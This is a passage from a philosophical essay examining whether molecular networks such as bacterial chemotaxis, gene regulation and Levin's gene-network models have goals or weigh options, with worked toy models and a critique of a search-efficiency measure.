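activity = methylation − attractant.

In each tick of time, CheR adds 5 units of methylation, and CheB removes half as many units as the current activity.

| Moment | Attractant | Methylation | Activity | Swimming |
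|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0 | 10 | 10 | Usual tumbling |
| Attractant arrives | 4 | 10 | 6 | Far fewer tumbles |
| One tick later | 4 | 12 | 8 | Fewer tumbles |
| Two ticks later | 4 | 13 | 9 | Slightly fewer tumbles |
| Much later | 4 | 14 | 10 | Usual tumbling |
| Attractant disappears | 0 | 14 | 14 | More tumbles |
| Much later again | 0 | 10 | 10 | Usual tumbling |

Methylation stops changing only when CheB removes exactly 5 units per tick, which happens at an activity of 10 whether the attractant is at 0, 4 or 400. The activity therefore always returns to the same baseline.

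Barkai and Leibler proposed in 1997 that the real network works in roughly this way. Two years later, they and two colleagues tested the idea by changing the amount of CheR in living bacteria. This altered how often the bacteria tumbled at rest and how quickly they adapted, but the bacteria still returned accurately to their own baseline. Similarly, if CheR in the toy model adds 6 units per tick instead of 5, the baseline moves to 12, and the activity returns to 12 after every change.

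### What the comparison achieves

The methylation level records the recent concentration, and the bacterium's next move depends on how the current concentration differs from it. One might go further and call that record a prediction that the concentration will stay the same. The activity would then resemble the prediction error that dopamine neurons signal.

But suppose that the attractant rises by 1 every tick. In the toy model, the activity settles at 8, where methylation also rises by 1 every tick, and stays there while the rise continues. A system that learned to predict the rise would return to 10. The bacterium benefits from staying at 8, because it should keep going while conditions are improving. The methylation level therefore makes more sense as a record of where the cell has been than as a forecast.

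The network also has no options in the sense of the four criteria, even though the cell can either run or tumble. Nothing in it represents where a longer run would take the cell, and nothing could represent where a tumble would lead, because the direction is random.

In an experiment that comes closer to a choice, Kalinin and colleagues (2010) put *E. coli* between two attractants whose concentrations rose in opposite directions. The bacteria's direction depended on the ratio between two kinds of receptor. The receptor network would probably pass the switching test proposed for the chess program, because how strong one attractant must be to win depends on the strength of the other. Yet the two signals just add up at the same enzymes. Passing the test can show that a system weighs one thing against another, but we need separate evidence that those things are possible futures.

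Kalinin and colleagues also found that the ratio of receptors varied with the density of the bacterial culture, so bacteria from a crowded culture could prefer the other attractant. This looks a little like re-ranking two goals, but the same receptors both detect an attractant and determine its weight. The network lacks a separate goal state because it can't change that weight without also changing how it detects the attractant.

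The steering network meets the criterion of error more closely. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals it can't use as food. On Millikan's account, the drop in CheA activity then misrepresents the surroundings as getting better, because natural selection favoured the response for leading bacteria to better places. The network responds to harmful chemicals in a similar way, but it registers only that conditions are getting worse now. The rest of the cell makes the network's proteins, so if anything is at stake, it is at stake for the bacterium, which maintains itself, rather than for the network.

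### Preparing for the next sugar

Other molecular networks do respond to a change before it happens. As *E. coli* moves through the gut, it usually meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Amir Mitchell and colleagues (2009) found that lactose also partly switches on the genes for using maltose. When they grew bacteria for about 500 generations with lactose but no maltose afterwards, the early response weakened. This suggests that selection had maintained the response because maltose usually followed lactose.

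So the activity of the maltose genes can represent a sugar that hasn't arrived, and can be wrong if none comes. This is at least as good a case as the Purkinje cell's learned pause, although the genes' response evolved rather than being learned. On Millikan's view of what states are about, it meets the first criterion for considering options. Like the Purkinje cell, though, the network prepares for a single outcome and doesn't compare it with any alternatives.

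Computer models suggest that a gene network, in which the product of one gene switches others on or off, could learn within one cell's lifetime. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues have looked for learning in such models. Chis-Ciure and Levin report in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* that the models can show habituation, sensitisation and Pavlovian conditioning. To test for conditioning, the researchers stimulate a gene that triggers a response together with one that doesn't. Afterwards, stimulating the second gene alone triggers the response.

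It takes surprisingly little to produce this. Suppose that drug A triggers a response and drug B does not. A third gene, M, comes on when both drugs are present, and its own product then keeps it on. The rules are

M is on if M was already on, or if A and B are both present;

the response occurs if A is present, or if B is present and M is on.

Before training, B alone produces no response. After one pairing with A, M stays on and B alone produces the response. The wiring never changes, and after training nothing in the network represents A or its return. M only makes the network react to B as it already reacted to A. Because we know the whole mechanism, we can see that this is conditioning without any expectation, a possibility nobody could rule out for *Paramecium*.

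These simulations show that networks of this design could learn if the models describe the genes accurately and other processes in the cell don't erase the memory. The experiment on cultured human cells, whose response depended on the number of drug pulses, is evidence that molecular pathways can store a history of stimulation, but nobody conditioned the cells to associate one signal with another.

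### Agents of every size

Levin thinks that biologists should stop looking for a line between systems that have goals and systems that don't. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) argued that biologists' caution about the language of goals had become too restrictive. They urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, though unthinking ones. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post about the essay, notes that Levin and Dennett did not claim that simple systems are conscious.

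Mind Matters' critical article *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020) quotes their main proposal at length. They reject the view that humans have real goals and everything else has only "as if" goals, and instead rank agents by the scale of the goals they can pursue. A single cell pursues goals on roughly its own scale, such as keeping its internal conditions steady, while tissues and animals can pursue larger ones. Levin calls the scale of the largest goal a system can reliably reach its "cognitive light cone".

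The ranking has no obvious lower end. Levin and Dennett mention smart enzymes and ribosomes. Levin and the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste later wrote that intelligence is evident "down to motor proteins and molecular networks" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Can Computers — and People — Learn To Think From the Bottom Up?*).

But we can't use a scale for goals to determine whether something has a goal. Readers of "The beginnings of purpose" complained that the essay never defined the word. One of them suggested that a goal is any property of a system that tends to move it, or its surroundings, towards a particular state away from equilibrium, and accepted that whirlpools would qualify. A river would also score well on the scale, since it reaches the sea around most obstacles and over hundreds of kilometres.

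Quanta Magazine (2026) presents the opposite view with the example of a hare facing a predator. The hare's genes may make it cautious in general, but the hare must decide whether to dart left or right, based on what it has learned and what is happening at that moment. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told the magazine that he understands agency as the capacity to act for one's own reasons. This supports the level claim for genes, but it doesn't show that nothing smaller than a hare could have reasons.

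Levin's best evidence comes from living flatworms, which can regrow a severed head. As Chis-Ciure and Levin describe, researchers briefly treated worms with a drug that altered the pattern of voltages across their tissues. The worms still looked normal, with one head each. But when the researchers cut them up, the middle pieces each grew two heads, and kept doing so after later cuts.

Chis-Ciure and Levin say that the altered pattern represents a body that doesn't exist yet. That description is reasonable because the pattern differs from the worm's present anatomy and guides what the cells build. The pattern also looks like a separate goal state, since the researchers could change it without changing the body. But they changed it as someone turns a thermostat's dial, so the worm did not revise its own goal. Molecules implement the pattern, but it belongs to a tissue of many cells, and no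 molecular network inside a single cell holds the plan for two heads.

### Measuring a search

To put intelligence on one scale, Chis-Ciure and Levin treat organisms as searching a "problem space". It consists of the states a system could be in, the moves between them, the moves that physical limits forbid, a way of evaluating states, and a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system looks. They then define search efficiency as

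K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by moving at random, and τ_agent is the cost for the actual system. A K of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and each extra point means that it is ten times more efficient.

Their simpler example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical signal over ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres. A wandering amoeba spreads out at about 35 square micrometres per minute, so a random search would take roughly

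100² / 35 = 286 minutes, or about 17,000 seconds.

They estimate that an amoeba following the signal takes 100 seconds, so K = log₁₀(17,000/100) ≈ 2.2. That time seems too short, since it implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute and these amoebae usually crawl at about 10. At the slower speed, K is about 1.5.

A system can have a high K without representing any alternatives. A table that lists a move for every chess position would score higher than a program that searches, because it finds its move at once, although it considers nothing. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that cells and tissues evaluate options over a finite horizon, but their estimates of that horizon measure how long a process takes, and a slow process need not involve looking ahead. They estimate the amoeba's horizon from the time a signal takes to diffuse across the cell, about a third of a second, which comes to one step. For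 flatworms, they divide a six-hour stage in the life of a stem cell into seconds and get about 22,000 steps. By the same method, a cake that takes an hour to bake has a horizon of 3,600 steps.

The measure may also include too much, because a sinking grain of sand scores far higher than the amoeba. A grain a tenth of a millimetre across sinks through ten centimetres of water in about 12 seconds. If it moved only through the random jostling of water molecules, the same distance would take more than 70,000 years, by the formula used for the amoeba. This gives the grain a K of about 11.

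Chis-Ciure and Levin answer this by requiring that the evaluation reflect objectives inherent in the system, and that the random search face the same physical constraints as the real one. The sand has no objectives, and gravity would constrain the random search too. But then someone has to establish that a system has an objective before calculating K, so calculating K can't establish that it has one.

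The baseline matters just as much for a living organism. Their second example is a flatworm that loses its head in a barium solution and grows a barium-resistant one within 37 days. They give it a K of 21 by assuming that its cells had to find the one working combination of ten genes among about 5.6 × 10²⁷. Nobody has counted how many combinations would work, and if a trillion would, K falls to 9.

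Chis-Ciure and Levin also consider the objection that everyone already knew organisms do better than chance. They reply that K lets researchers compare systems and test the claim with numbers. This reply is fair for systems whose goals are not in dispute. They also grant that K isn't cognition in the demanding sense used by the philosopher Fred Adams, who requires states that represent things in particular ways and can misrepresent them.

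### Numbers that take detours

Levin's group has applied the idea of a problem space to sorting algorithms, which are much simpler than a cell. A sorting algorithm normally has one central procedure that puts a list of numbers in order. In the simulations in *Classical sorting algorithms as a model of morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024), each number instead followed its own rule for when to swap places, and the researchers "froze" some numbers by stopping them from following their rules.

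These lists handled frozen numbers better than the usual versions did. Sometimes a list became less orderly before getting past an obstacle, which the researchers compared to delayed gratification. When the researchers mixed numbers that followed two different algorithms, those with the same algorithm tended to cluster during the sorting, although the code included no instruction to do so.

A list of four numbers shows how a detour can arise. Suppose that neighbours swap whenever the larger one is on the left:

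3 4 1 2 → 3 1 4 2 → 1 3 2 4 → 1 2 3 4.

At the start, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. After the first swap only one is, so by this count the list becomes less ordered before it is sorted. But the program only compares neighbouring numbers. Nothing in it represents the sorted list, the temporary loss of order or any other route.

The clustering is more surprising, and it is a good reason not to assume that reading a program's code tells us everything the program will do. But behaviour that nobody programmed can be entirely reactive, and we can see from the rules that the clustering is reactive in this way.

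### The description that works best

Levin's general reply to objections like these is pragmatic. He and Chis-Ciure say that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which methods work for dealing with it, from control engineering to psychoanalysis. In their view, such claims depend on the observer, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and researchers should judge them by how much they help with prediction, control and discovery. Levin and Watson also take a pragmatic approach in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, arguing that neither the usual machine metaphors nor a strict division between machines and minds can bring together the mechanisms and goals that biologists find in living things.

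The reply has some force in medicine. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020) summarises Levin and Dennett's warning that bioengineers who try to micromanage cells like "dumb bricks" will fail to build working organs. Signalling cells to build an eye may be easier than putting every cell in place. The gene network models also suggest that if doctors could pair a powerful drug with a harmless one, they might later get the benefit from the harmless one alone, with fewer side effects. Someone who thought of the network as trainable would be more likely to try this.

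If it worked in patients, that would show that the network stores its history and that doctors can use this. It wouldn't distinguish a network that expects the powerful drug from one with a gene like M that stays on, because we would predict the same result for either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the network, as the engineer did by reading the chess program's log, or find an intervention that affects the two differently.

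Levin can say that human goals depend on the observer too, so he isn't giving cells' goals a lower status than ours. That makes his position consistent, but it changes the question to which description helps us most. The answer can differ for a surgeon and a chemist working on the same cell, whereas the observer makes no difference to whether the cell compared two futures before it moved.

### Sloman on chemistry below the neuron

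Sloman became much more interested in molecules in his later work. His *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* describes the Meta-Morphogenesis project, which began in 2011 and looks for overlooked steps in the evolution of biological information processing. Alan Turing's 1952 paper on how chemical reactions could form patterns in growing organisms helped inspire the project. In *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness* (2020), Sloman asks why Turing turned to chemistry so soon after his famous 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He finds a clue in the 1950 paper, where Turing remarks that chemical phenomena in the nervous system are at least as important as electrical ones.

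Sloman's conjecture concerns how people discover that something is impossible. A child can see that it is impossible to separate two solid linked rings, and ancient geometers made deep discoveries about space without modern logic. Sloman suspected that neither digital, logic-based computation nor networks that learn statistical patterns could explain such discoveries. He thought brains might use chemistry inside neurons, which combines continuous changes with sudden jumps between states.

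Sloman proposed no mechanism, and he wasn't convinced by Penrose and Hameroff's suggestion that tiny tubes inside neurons provide one. The lack of a satisfactory explanation at the level of neurons is only weak evidence for one at the level of molecules. Even if he was right, the chemistry would be part of what implements the child's thinking. The child would still be the one who sees that the rings can't separate, so the intentional description would still apply to the child rather than to the molecules.

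Elsewhere in the 2020 paper, Sloman discusses molecules in their own right. He writes that we can't understand how organisms use the information in DNA by thinking of an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, but he also calls genetic information "partly desire-like". A desire leads an agent to change the world to fit it, and genes help to build a body that meets the organism's needs. Where molecular processes detect needs and select between responses, he is willing to speak of "minimal forms of consciousness at molecular scales".

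In 1978 Sloman contrasted computers that could contain purposes with clocks and typewriters that could not. The 2020 paper draws a similar contrast between levers and gear wheels, which merely pass on physical influences, and control processes that combine information in ways that depend on the context. Bacterial chemotaxis seems to belong in the second group. Some molecules would then be grouped with the chess program, but by a weaker criterion, since selecting between responses requires much less than comparing possible futures.

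Sloman's own example of primitive decision-making requires more. An animal needs a material that it can get from two places. The farther one is close to a source of something else it may need later, so the longer trip could be the better choice. To choose it for that reason, the animal has to take account of a need that hasn't arisen yet, and Sloman doesn't claim that any network of molecules does this. He thought a more advanced biology might have to replace words like "information" and "consciousness" with a much larger vocabulary for the many kinds of control in living things. He compared this to how physicists came to distinguish weight from several kinds of mass.
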